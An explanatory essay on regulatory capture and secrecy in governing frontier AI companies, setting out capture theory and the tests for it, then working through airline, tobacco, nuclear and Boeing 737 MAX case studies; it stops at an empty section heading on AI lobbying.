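# Regulatory Capture and Secrecy in the Governance of Frontier AI Developers

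## What regulatory capture means and how to test for it

Regulatory capture occurs when firms steer a law, rule or agency that regulates them away from the public interest and towards their own. Economists and political scientists developed the idea mostly by studying American industries such as railways, trucking and oil. Critics now apply it to frontier developers, the companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Governments in the United States and Europe have begun to write rules for these companies, which take part in the drafting. The companies also hold most of the facts a regulator would need, and much of what they know about their models never becomes public.

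There can be good reasons for both the influence and the secrecy. A developer understands its product better than any official does, and a detailed public account of how a model could help someone build a weapon would be dangerous. But showing that a company shaped a rule in its favor requires knowing what it asked for, and companies make many of their requests in private. Distinguishing capture from ordinary participation also requires a stricter definition of capture than the one used in political argument.

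### Stigler, Yandle and Wagner

The best-known version of the idea comes from the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

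Stigler began with the power to coerce, which a state has and no company does. An industry can use that power to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hamper substitute products or fix prices. He asked why American oil refiners had obtained import quotas rather than cash subsidies, which look simpler. By his figures, the quotas cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, while the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He answered that the refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every newcomer to refining. He therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

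Voters put up with such arrangements because each of them loses little. An oil quota costs a consumer too little money to justify the effort of learning about it and fighting it, whereas a small group of producers has a great deal at stake and can organise. Stigler took this argument from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

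His evidence was mixed. By the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, and railways had reason to want low limits because trucks were taking their short-haul freight. Stigler compared the states and found higher limits for four-wheel trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where the average rail haul was longer (so that trucks competed less with trains) and where the roads were better. Together these factors explained about half of the variation. But the effect of road quality fits a public-interest account equally well, since heavy trucks break up poor roads. Texas and Louisiana provide stronger evidence for his theory. They allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of payload if it served a single railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Concern for the road surface does not explain that difference. A few such cases do not establish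 a general rule, however, and a fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

Stigler said little about the campaigners who often support an industry's request for a rule. The economist Bruce Yandle addressed their role. In 1976 he joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. He found that many already knew it, and that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains such fears using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because the laws remove their competition for a day. The regulators are also content because the laws are easy to administer.

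The two groups need not conspire, and the Baptists may be sincere. Yandle later called his theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. The theory leaves open whether the Baptists are right when bootleggers also benefit, a question that matters a great deal for AI. Sunday closing laws might reduce drunkenness and enrich bootleggers at the same time.

Under American administrative law, an agency that is writing a rule must consider every comment it receives, and nothing limits how much anyone may submit. Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) argues that this lets well-funded participants gain control through volume. Their letters, meetings, technical memoranda, petitions and threats of appeal wear down the agency's staff. Groups with less money cannot keep up with the reading and drop out, and those who remain shape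 the result. Wagner, whose main examples are pollution rules, argues that this "information capture" can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, and even when the dominant participants are not trying to manipulate anyone. Excess information is almost the reverse of secrecy, but it has much the same effect on outsiders, who cannot follow how the agency reached its decision.

### The capture test

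Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, both of Harvard, thought that scholars and journalists had become far too quick to find capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set three requirements for anyone who makes the claim:

- a stated account of the public interest, definite enough that others could show it to be mistaken;
- a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
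- action by the industry that it intended to cause the shift, and that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The public interest is hard to define. Carpenter and Moss mention the repeated decisions of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics as possible measures, but do not choose between them. In ProMarket, Carpenter also suggested using the purpose that the legislature wrote into the statute. That works when an agency applies an existing law, but helps much less when the dispute is over what the law should be, as it usually is with AI. Someone who cares most about cheap and varied AI products and someone who cares most about preventing a catastrophe can look at the same licensing rule and disagree about whether policy has moved away from the public interest at all. The test does not settle their disagreement, but it does require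 each of them to say which measure they are using.

Capture requires a shift in policy, so lobbying alone proves little. A company may lobby hard and fail to change the policy. It may also lobby for something that serves the public, or correctly tell a legislator that a draft clause is technically impossible.

A company's approval of a rule is weak evidence of capture. Almost every regulation benefits somebody, so an analyst who looks for beneficiaries will almost certainly find some. Carpenter and Moss list other explanations for a benefit to industry, including coincidence, official mistakes and the side effects of a rule that serves the public well. Stigler, by contrast, held that an analyst should deduce a law's true purpose from its effects. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the American cotton-dust standard once they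 complied with it. He inferred that they valued the cost of compliance as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing a federal rule would also explain why the firms stopped asking.

Evidence of motive is not enough to establish capture either. In an 1892 letter, the most quoted document in the field, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railways' view in time and to shield them from harsher laws. The letter records a prediction by someone with a stake in the outcome, and Carpenter and Moss insist that it is not evidence of what the commission went on to do.

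This standard is demanding, and they admit that it may lead them to miss real cases. They find the evidence on intent incomplete even for the former airline regulator, which they consider the closest to a proven case in America. The standard also fits poorly with Wagner's theory. If a large volume of comments shifts a rule towards industry without anyone intending it, the public is worse off, but the result doesn't count as capture. That seems acceptable as long as nobody takes "not capture" to mean "no harm done".

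A captured regulation can still be worth keeping. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak when industry influence reduces a regulation's benefit but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or wholly replaced. They expect weak capture to be fairly common, and the sensible response to it is to repair the regulation.

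### Burdening rivals and escaping burdens

Critics who say an industry has captured its regulator may mean opposite things. Stigler worried about firms that obtain rules to keep competitors out, which Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture. They use "corrosive capture" for firms that block or weaken rules that would have cost them money. A weakened rule may remain in effect formally while the agency barely enforces it. Rules can also be weakened through preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised. Carpenter and Moss are more hesitant to call it capture when an elected legislature loosens a rule than when an agency does so on its own.

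AI companies face both accusations. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI-safety campaigners as Baptists and large developers as bootleggers, who gain if strict rules raise their smaller rivals' costs. It grants that many campaigners are sincere. It explains why developers might want such rules but documents no case of a developer obtaining one. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge made the opposite accusation in a 2025 paper subtitled *How "AI Safety" is Leveraged Against Regulatory Oversight*, which is cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026). Both accusations could be true of one company at different times, or in different clauses of one bill, but they need different evidence.

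An example with invented numbers shows how much a rule's effects depend on its details. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to run safety tests and file reports, which costs each developer 10 million dollars a year regardless of size. Now suppose the legislature exempts firms with annual revenue below 500 million dollars.

| Invented firm | Annual revenue | Cost as share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as share of revenue, with exemption |
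| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | $20 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Middle | $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| Small | $50 million | 20% | 0% |

Without the exemption, the law costs the small firm 400 times as much as the large one relative to revenue, and might well put it out of business. The large firm could welcome such a law for commercial reasons alone. With the exemption, the large firm pays 10 million dollars that its small rival does not, which puts it at a modest disadvantage. The middle firm, which has just reached the threshold, is now worst off because its cost relative to revenue is 40 times the large firm's.

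If the small firm grows by 60 per cent a year, its revenue passes 500 million dollars in the fifth year and it starts to pay. Rules that apply above a fixed level of model capability or size raise a related problem. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) warns that today's frontier models soon become ordinary, so such a threshold comes to cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

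Real rules have had the effect in the table's third column. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises the views of the economist Sam Peltzman, who says that established firms can bear the cost of proving new drugs safe and effective, as American law requires, more easily than small innovators can. He says the same of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which led many smaller banks to leave the business. A rule can save lives and also reduce competition, and Peltzman does not conclude that these rules were bad on balance.

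So a developer's support for "regulation" means almost nothing until one knows the law's clauses. If the large firm in the example backed the law and fought the exemption, it would be acting as Stigler predicted. If it backed the law with the exemption in place, its support would be hard to explain with the entry-barrier theory, but corrosive capture might still explain it. If the legislature had been considering a stricter law that would cost the firm 200 million dollars a year, the firm would save 190 million by getting the mild one passed instead, while appearing to support regulation.

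Exemptions can come from lobbying too. Under the oil quotas Stigler studied, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily oil use, and the largest received 3.8 per cent. He took this as a sign that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

### Why frontier AI may be prone to capture

Few companies can build a frontier model. Ball sees this as an advantage for government, which can watch a handful of firms without a large new bureaucracy. By Stigler's reasoning it is also a danger, because he expected a concentrated industry to put more resources into campaigning for legislation than a scattered one.

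Most of the expertise is inside those companies, so an official who wants to know whether a proposed test is feasible, or what a model did in training, will often have to ask the developer. The R Street Institute argues that developers can use this advantage to shape legal definitions so that others bear the cost of compliance. Carpenter and Moss, following the legal scholar James Kwak, also describe a subtler possibility called cultural capture, in which officials who deal with an industry every day start to share its assumptions and vocabulary without noticing. Carpenter and Moss hold this claim to the same standard as any other claim of capture, which requires that the companies set out to shape the officials' thinking and that the public lost by it.

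Rapid technological change makes both problems worse. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) describes regulators who have to guess how a technology will develop and write down answers before the questions have settled. Formal rulemaking is slow, so agencies turn to guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are harder for outsiders to observe. Dickinson concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technology to existing general law, and the R Street Institute favours private governance. The risk of capture alone does not justify either conclusion. An industry that can shape a strict rule in its favour can also profit from having no rule, and Carpenter and Moss complain that scholars have long moved too quickly from finding capture to recommending deregulation.

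A serious reply to all this is that companies with opposed interests check one another. A licence requirement that suits a developer selling access to a closed model could ruin one that gives away open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The losing company has the money and knowledge to object publicly. The R Street Institute itself cites research in which the technical lead has passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind. Stigler's own data also lend the reply some support. He found that veterinarians obtained licensing laws later in states with many livestock relative to the rural population. Their customers are mostly livestock farmers, who share an interest in low fees.

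But rivalry among firms is an uneven check on capture. Carpenter and Moss observe that firms can unite more easily behind lighter rules than behind barriers, because lighter rules may save all of them money while a barrier helps some and hurts others. If this is right, rivalry among AI developers should protect the public fairly well against a licensing scheme designed for one or two of them, but much less well against the weakening of a duty they all dislike, such as publishing the results of failed safety tests.

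### How the law keeps information secret

Several legal instruments limit what rivals, journalists and courts can see, and therefore what they can check. These instruments differ in who can use them, and each has a legitimate purpose. This account follows American federal law, which governs most frontier developers.

A government classifies information by legally restricting it to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. The president and officials he authorizes decide what to classify. A company cannot classify anything itself, though it may have to guard classified material it handles for the government. Classification is meant to keep adversaries from learning things that would damage national security, and a test showing that a model can help design a biological weapon is an obvious candidate. Executive Order 13526, which set out the system in 2009, forbids officials to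 classify information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

Export controls restrict the transfer of goods, software and technical knowledge to foreign countries and foreign nationals, in order to keep militarily useful technology from rival states. The Commerce Department administers them for products with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department for weapons. Showing controlled technical data to a foreign employee inside the United States can count as an export. A developer cannot impose a control, but it can cite one as its reason for withholding technical details. Federal law also keeps much of the information in export licence applications confidential.

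A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects as long as its owner keeps it confidential. A company can claim one without an official's permission. A frontier developer's trade secrets can include its training methods and its model's parameters. The protection lets a firm invest in research without losing the results to a departing employee or a thief, but the firm must generally still give the information to a regulator with the legal power to demand it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects a person who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime.

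Under the Freedom of Information Act, the main American public-records law, anyone may request documents that a federal agency holds. The agency can refuse under nine exemptions, which cover, among other things, classified material, confidential commercial information supplied by a company, and officials' internal deliberations. Such exemptions encourage companies to be candid with the government and let officials argue freely before they decide. The agency decides whether to refuse, but a company can object to a planned release and sue to stop it. In 2019 the Supreme Court made refusal easier by holding that commercial information can be confidential even if its release would cause no substantial competitive harm. The Act does not apply to documents that a company never gave to the government.

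A non-disclosure agreement is a contract, so any two parties can make one, and it binds only those who sign. Developers use these agreements with employees, customers and the outside experts who test their models, and agencies use them with advisers. They let outsiders examine an unreleased model without passing its details to a competitor, but they can also silence the people best placed to report a danger. Federal securities rules, for example, forbid companies to use such agreements to stop anyone from reporting possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

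The instrument that covers a document shows who had the power to withhold it, but not who wanted it withheld. A developer can urge officials to classify an embarrassing test result, and an agency can require a non-disclosure agreement from participants in its testing programme. Who wanted the secrecy is decisive under the capture test, but establishing this requires drafts, letters or testimony, which the same instruments may also cover.

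## How airlines, tobacco, nuclear power and aircraft makers shaped their own rules

The letters, drafts and testimony needed to support a claim of capture are available for a few older industries, usually because something had gone wrong first. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to hand over millions of pages of internal documents. Congress obtained about 600,000 pages from Boeing, its regulator and others after two crashes. The official historian of American nuclear regulation had unrestricted access to the files. Fewer private records are available for airlines, but economists could measure how much regulation cost passengers. The evidence does not fully meet all three of Carpenter and Moss's requirements for capture in any of these industries.

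### Airlines

In 1938 Congress gave a federal agency, soon renamed the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), the power to decide which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. Industry leaders and officials had studied the matter together for several months beforehand, according to EBSCO's *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic*, so the airlines helped design the regulation. The public reason was that a young industry needed protection. Railways still dominated passenger and freight traffic, and legislators thought that aviation would not develop without protection and subsidy, according to FindLaw, a legal reference site.

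The board recognised the 16 "trunk" airlines, which already ran scheduled national and international services, and admitted no other trunk airline in the next forty years. It refused nearly a hundred petitions for new service, though it let smaller local carriers onto feeder routes. Even established airlines struggled to expand. The board failed to act on Continental's request for a route, and the Library of Congress (2022) describes similar setbacks for numerous carriers that wanted to add flights or discount their fares.

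The board had no power over flights within one state, so economists could compare fares on those flights with the fares it regulated. In the mid-1970s a flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco cost $22.50 at the Californian fare and $44 at the board's. William Jordan of the University of California, Los Angeles, compared Californian routes with interstate routes in the Northeast and concluded that interstate fares in 1965 would have been 32 to 47 per cent lower without the board, as Reason's *Trends* (1973), a column in a libertarian magazine, reported. Theodore Keeler of Berkeley estimated that fares on busy routes would also have been lower under lighter regulation. GAO, the audit office of Congress, examined the assumptions of Keeler's study one by one and extended it to the years 1969 to 1974.

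California also regulated its airlines' prices, in some ways more severely than the board did, so these comparisons do not show what fares would have been in a free market. They compare a regulator that held fares down with one that held them up, which may be more useful for assessing a claim of capture.

Airlines that could not compete on price spent part of the extra revenue from high fares competing for the same passengers in other ways. Keeler blamed high fares partly on too much competition in service, mainly through frequent flights. Two of the board's own economists, Kaplan and Graham, agreed in *Airline Deregulation Is Working* that the board had deliberately set fares above cost in many markets, and that this encouraged airlines to provide services nobody needed. Stigler's theory explains why an industry would want such regulation, but it is less able to explain why some airlines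 gained so little from it.

Whether the board was captured depends on the definition of the public interest. If it means cheap travel, the shift away from it is clear. The shift is less clear if the public interest is the purpose Congress wrote into the statute, as Carpenter suggested. The 1938 Act directed the board to promote civil aviation and to allow competition only as far as the "sound development" of air transport required, so the board could say with some justification that it was doing its job. The evidence of the airlines' intent is also incomplete, as Carpenter and Moss acknowledge.

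The regime ended anyway. *Financial Implications of Regulatory Change in the Airline Industry* (Levine, 1976) traced proposals for major reform back to 1951, but politicians took little interest until the 1970s. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings, and his subcommittee concluded that Congress should limit the board's power to "control prices, restrict entry, and confer antitrust immunity". That spring the board's new chairman, John Robson, proposed an experiment letting airlines start and stop services as they liked. A Senate committee approved a reform bill by 11 votes to 2 in October 1977, after eighteen drafting sessions described in *Airline Deregulation* (Ascik, 1978), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

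The Airline Deregulation Act followed in 1978, over the objections of most of the large airlines, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Kaplan and Graham, writing before it closed, thought the results were far better than critics believed, though they worked for the agency that had begun the change. An industry can therefore lose a rule that benefits it, but in this case that took about 27 years from the first serious proposals, even though anyone could see the cost throughout that time by comparing two ticket prices.

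### Tobacco

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that it had none. Congress granted that authority in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, had campaigned for such a law for years. Its rivals R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it, and opponents called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Their complaint was consistent with Stigler's theory of regulation. Marlboro already accounted for about four in ten cigarettes sold in the United States, and a law that restricts advertising and new products tends to protect the leading brand.

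Philip Morris came to want a regulator because of heavy legal losses and collapsing public opinion in the late 1990s, according to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of the company's internal papers. In 1997 the company conceded that smoking was addictive "under some definitions". The next year it and three other manufacturers agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years.

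A 1999 presentation inside Philip Morris called it "desirable to work with regulators" on unsettled questions, such as which components of smoke matter and how to measure a reduction in harm. At the time, the industry was still fighting the FDA in court. The presentation also described a committee that the Institute of Medicine had formed at the FDA's request to study supposedly safer products. According to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke*, Philip Morris then set lawyers and consultants to work on ways of getting involved. This is direct evidence, which the airline case lacks, that the company meant to influence the science behind regulation, though it does not show which clauses of a law passed ten years later the company obtained.

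Some of those clauses did suit the industry. *Compromise or Capitulation?* objects most strongly to the Act's preemption clause, which stops states from setting their own standards for what goes into a cigarette or how companies label it. Without such preemption, states had been able to require fire-safe cigarettes while the industry blocked federal action. The paper also objects that the FDA must consider whether a standard is technically achievable and whether it would create demand for contraband, since both requirements give companies grounds to sue.

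These objections are fair, but the preemption had limits. The Act did not affect fire-safety rules, and states kept their powers over taxes, sales and where people may smoke. Massachusetts and California have since banned the sale of menthol cigarettes, which Congress had declined to do.

The rules on new products did more to shape competition. A product already on the market on 15 February 2007 could stay there. The maker of a newer product had to persuade the FDA either that it was substantially equivalent to an older one or that selling it was appropriate for the protection of public health. Ordinary cigarettes therefore stayed on sale without passing either test, while makers of possibly less harmful new products had to pass one before selling them.

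The FDA extended the Act to electronic cigarettes in 2016. Manufacturers, many of them small, eventually applied to sell millions of products, and the agency rejected nearly all of them. In October 2021 it authorised its first electronic cigarette, a product of R.J. Reynolds, which had fought the law but profited from the law's barrier to entry.

There is also a good public-health case for the Act. Its hurdle to market entry keeps out more addictive products as well as safer ones. According to *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products*, the FDA can limit harmful constituents, including nicotine as long as it does not eliminate it completely, and can require companies to disclose their ingredients and health research. The Act also banned flavourings other than menthol and misleading words such as "light" and "low tar", although bans on such words in other countries had done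 little to change smokers' beliefs, partly because the packs kept their familiar colours.

Cigarette companies also fought parts of the law. They sued over graphic warnings covering half of each pack, and an appeals court struck down the first set in 2012. The FDA issued a second set in 2020, and the companies were still winning postponements in December 2022, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*. These lawsuits are hard to reconcile with the view that the law served the industry throughout. This evidence is weaker for Philip Morris, which sued only over the second set.

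Whether the Act moved policy towards the industry depends on the starting point. The FDA had no authority over cigarettes before 2009, and compared with that, the Act moved policy towards public health. Some critics instead compared it with the FDA's powers over medicines. *Permissive nicotine regulation as a complement to traditional tobacco control* made that comparison for an unsuccessful 2004 version of the bill and found the bill weaker. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, the Act looks like weak capture at most. Philip Morris got a law that it could accept and its rivals disliked, but the public was probably still better off than with no law.

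### Nuclear power

Congress imposed secrecy on nuclear power before the industry existed. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the technology a government monopoly under a new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). It also restricted all data on atomic weapons, the production of their fuel and the use of that fuel to generate power, until the commission released them. This information was secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen, without an official having to classify it, and lawyers came to call it "born secret". A second Act in 1954 opened reactors to private companies and let them apply for access to restricted data. Congress adopted these rules because of the bomb and the cold war, and nothing suggests that companies sought them.

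The 1954 Act created another problem by making the AEC responsible for both promoting nuclear power and regulating it. This gave the agency a reason to protect the industry's growth even if no company had captured it. Mazuzan and Walker's official history of the early years, *Controlling the Atom*, found that the commission consistently tried to protect the public without imposing rules that would slow that growth.

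Nuclear companies asked for protection from lawsuits. J. Samuel Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992) traces the request to Francis McCune of General Electric, who warned before the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 that industry could not go ahead without government insurance against a catastrophe. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per plant, more than they had ever offered for any hazard. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million from the government. An aide to the congressional committee on atomic energy suggested that figure, which Walker calls rather arbitrary. It was a compromise between the Atomic Energy Commission and industry, which wanted unlimited cover, and members of Congress who wanted a limit.

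Congress had an estimate of the harm a reactor accident might do from WASH-740, a study by scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory, made at the AEC's request. It considered a reactor of 100 to 200 electrical megawatts. In the worst case, an accident would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of damage. The $560 million available would have covered 8 per cent of that damage, and victims would have had to ask Congress for more. The scientists thought such an accident extremely unlikely, but there was too little experience of operating reactors for them to say how unlikely.

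The industry had asked for the Act, but the Act also served a purpose that Congress had already adopted, so it is hard to say how much the companies' pressure changed. Victims also gained something, since a bankrupt utility might have paid them far less than $560 million. The coal industry opposed the Act most persistently. In 1964 a congressman from a coal district in Pennsylvania asked why taxpayers should underwrite the insurance if reactors were as safe as their owners claimed.

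### The unpublished accident study

Price-Anderson was due to expire in 1967. In 1964 Representative Chet Holifield, a senior member of the atomic energy committee, asked the AEC to update WASH-740 before requesting an extension. Some officials expected the new figures to be more reassuring. But reactors had grown much larger, and Brookhaven's scientists refused to assume that safety systems would work. They had been told to find the worst accident that nobody could show to be impossible. One of their estimates was 45,000 deaths. The scientists decided to leave casualties out of the report because the figures were so uncertain and likely to cause alarm. Their draft put the damage at $17 billion.

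Government officials were the first to want the study softened. Walker quotes an official in the AEC's reactor development division who feared that opponents, "including the coal lobby", would use the worst case and ignore every statement about its improbability. He proposed studying a milder accident instead. Clifford Beck, who led the work for the AEC's regulatory staff, suggested a short summary without numbers, followed months later by a detailed report. Beck faced a dilemma because a frightening study would help opponents of nuclear power, while a reassuring one would make the insurance look unnecessary.

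In January 1965, Beck sent the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry trade association, partly hoping that its experts would find reasons to lower the estimates. The committee's chairman, Harold Vann, recommended telling Congress only that the work was unfinished and that the consequences appeared "somewhat greater". At a meeting of the American Nuclear Society the next month, many delegates wanted the AEC to abandon the report. The five commissioners, who learned of the problem only in March, were inclined to follow Vann's advice. One of them, John Palfrey, objected that the commission was in effect calling the risk small enough to impose on large populations but too large for the companies to bear.

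Palfrey lost the argument and then went along with the decision. In June 1965 the AEC sent the committee a two-page letter that Holifield had approved in draft. It said that a major accident had become less likely but that its consequences could be "substantially more" than the 1957 study had estimated, and it gave no figures. A commissioner persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention the new study. When David Pesonen, who had led a campaign against a Californian reactor, asked for a copy, Palfrey replied that no new report existed.

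The AEC withheld the study by leaving it unfinished, which required no secrecy law and made Palfrey's answer accurate in a narrow sense. The working papers became public in 1973. Some later accounts, including Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, describe the update as if the AEC had issued it in 1965.

This comes closer to capture than the insurance does, because industry representatives asked the regulator to withhold information and it did. But officials had been looking for ways to downplay the findings before any company saw a draft. Walker concludes only that the industry's complaints reinforced their reluctance, and he puts more weight on the AEC's commitment to developing nuclear power. He also argues that the update contained no major new insight for engineers. The public, however, lost the chance to judge whether a larger risk was worth taking, while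 the AEC was consulting the industry about that risk in private.

Rivalry with coal also failed to protect the public. In the spring of 1965, the AEC and the coal lobby informally agreed to drop criticisms of each other that the public needed to hear. Coal's representatives would stop attacking reactors on safety, and the AEC would stop blaming coal plants for air pollution.

### Confidential plant ratings

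After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Teams that include staff from other utilities visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The institute gives the grade to the company's chief executive and discusses it with the other chief executives at a private annual meeting. The industry's insurer uses the grades in setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can read the inspection reports, but the public cannot.

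The institute defends this secrecy by arguing that people speak more frankly in private. It made this argument in a lawsuit over incident reports it had voluntarily given the NRC. A campaign group founded by Ralph Nader had requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, and the institute said plant staff would stop volunteering their mistakes if the reports became public. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold the reports, partly to protect the flow of this kind of information.

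The institute could be blunt. In January 1988 its president wrote to the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had slept on duty, and severely criticized the company's management. The company's two most senior executives soon left. An industry body would probably not publish such a letter about one of its own members.

None of this shows how much confidentiality adds to candour, because no comparable group of plants received public grades. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the 1980s and 1990s, but the NRC was also tightening its rules at the time. Peach Bottom also shows the limits of private pressure. The institute had criticised the plant for years, and the letter came ten months after the NRC had ordered the plant to shut down. Confidential grading seems to have worked best when backed by a public regulator.

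### Boeing's delegated certification

An American aircraft maker cannot deliver a new model to airlines until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it as safe. The FAA lacks the staff to check everything, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. These authorised representatives act for the FAA, but a company such as Boeing pays their salaries. Flying became far safer during the decades in which the FAA relied on this arrangement, despite the apparent conflict of interest.

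The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The MAX had larger engines than earlier models, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes that sensor gave false readings, so MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down.

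The most detailed inquiry is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. They found several matters that Boeing's representatives knew about and, as far as the staff could establish, never reported to the FAA:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Four representatives knew of the test.
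- In 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed.
- In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation of MCAS and about faulty sensor data, both of which contributed to the crashes.
- In 2017 and 2018 a representative knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft on which a warning of disagreement between the two sensors did not work.

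The FAA also lacked information for one of its own decisions. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The House staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them in 2022, and prosecutors never charged the other.

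The House staff blamed "regulatory capture", but deceiving a regulator is different from capturing one, since a captured official knows the facts and gives way. The report's better evidence for capture includes cases where FAA managers overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing, one of them over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. Managers also exempted the MAX from a requirement for a modern crew-alerting system after Boeing argued that installing it was impractical and too expensive. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 43 per cent of respondents thought the FAA delegated too much to industry.

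Boeing's representatives were also under pressure. In an internal survey from 2016, 39 per cent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

A second, nonpartisan inquiry, by the DOT Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, according to a summary in Centre for Aviation's *US DoT finds weaknesses in US FAA certification and delegation processes* (2021). But the inquiry's report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that FAA guidance dealt poorly with new technology in an old design. The office also judged that the arrangement at Boeing did not make the representatives independent enough. The FAA accepted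 all 14 of the office's recommendations.

The House staff also conceded that Boeing broke no rule by withholding some of the information. For instance, it had no duty to report the ten-second simulator result. The rules were partly at fault, and the aviation industry had lobbied for more delegation. Congress granted some of what the industry wanted in an October 2018 law, but the FAA had certified the MAX a year and a half earlier, so the law cannot explain the certification.

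### Why some arrangements worked better than others

Four industries are too few to establish a rule, and the selection leans towards failures because disasters and lawsuits are usually what make internal records public. The differences between the industries are still instructive.

Confidentiality did the least damage where someone with the power to act had the information and no reason to suppress it. The public never saw INPO's grades, but the NRC could read the reports and had its own inspectors at every plant. At Boeing, the information often reached only people whose careers depended on the company. The AEC had the accident study, but it wanted the industry to grow, which gave it a reason to keep the figures from the public.

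Separating promotion from regulation helps with that last problem but does not solve it. Congress split up the AEC for this purpose in 1974. In 1996 it removed the promotion of aviation from the FAA's mission, but twenty years later FAA managers were still siding with Boeing against their own engineers.

Entry rules were most suspect when they exempted existing firms. The CAB guaranteed a place to the airlines operating in 1938, and the Tobacco Control Act did the same for cigarettes on the market in 2007, without requiring either to pass the test set for newcomers. Aircraft certification is also expensive enough to discourage new firms, but Boeing has to certify its new models too, so the public gets some benefit from the barrier.

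Outsiders also need a benchmark for judging the regulator. Passengers could compare two fares for the same flight, which helped end the CAB. Nobody outside Boeing and the FAA could have checked MCAS in a similar way, because even the pilots did not know it existed.

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress continued to let the FAA delegate work to manufacturers' employees but changed the terms. A December 2020 law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. It also gives the FAA a say in which employees may act on its behalf and bars their managers from interfering with that work.

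## Lobbying records and studies of AI companies' influence

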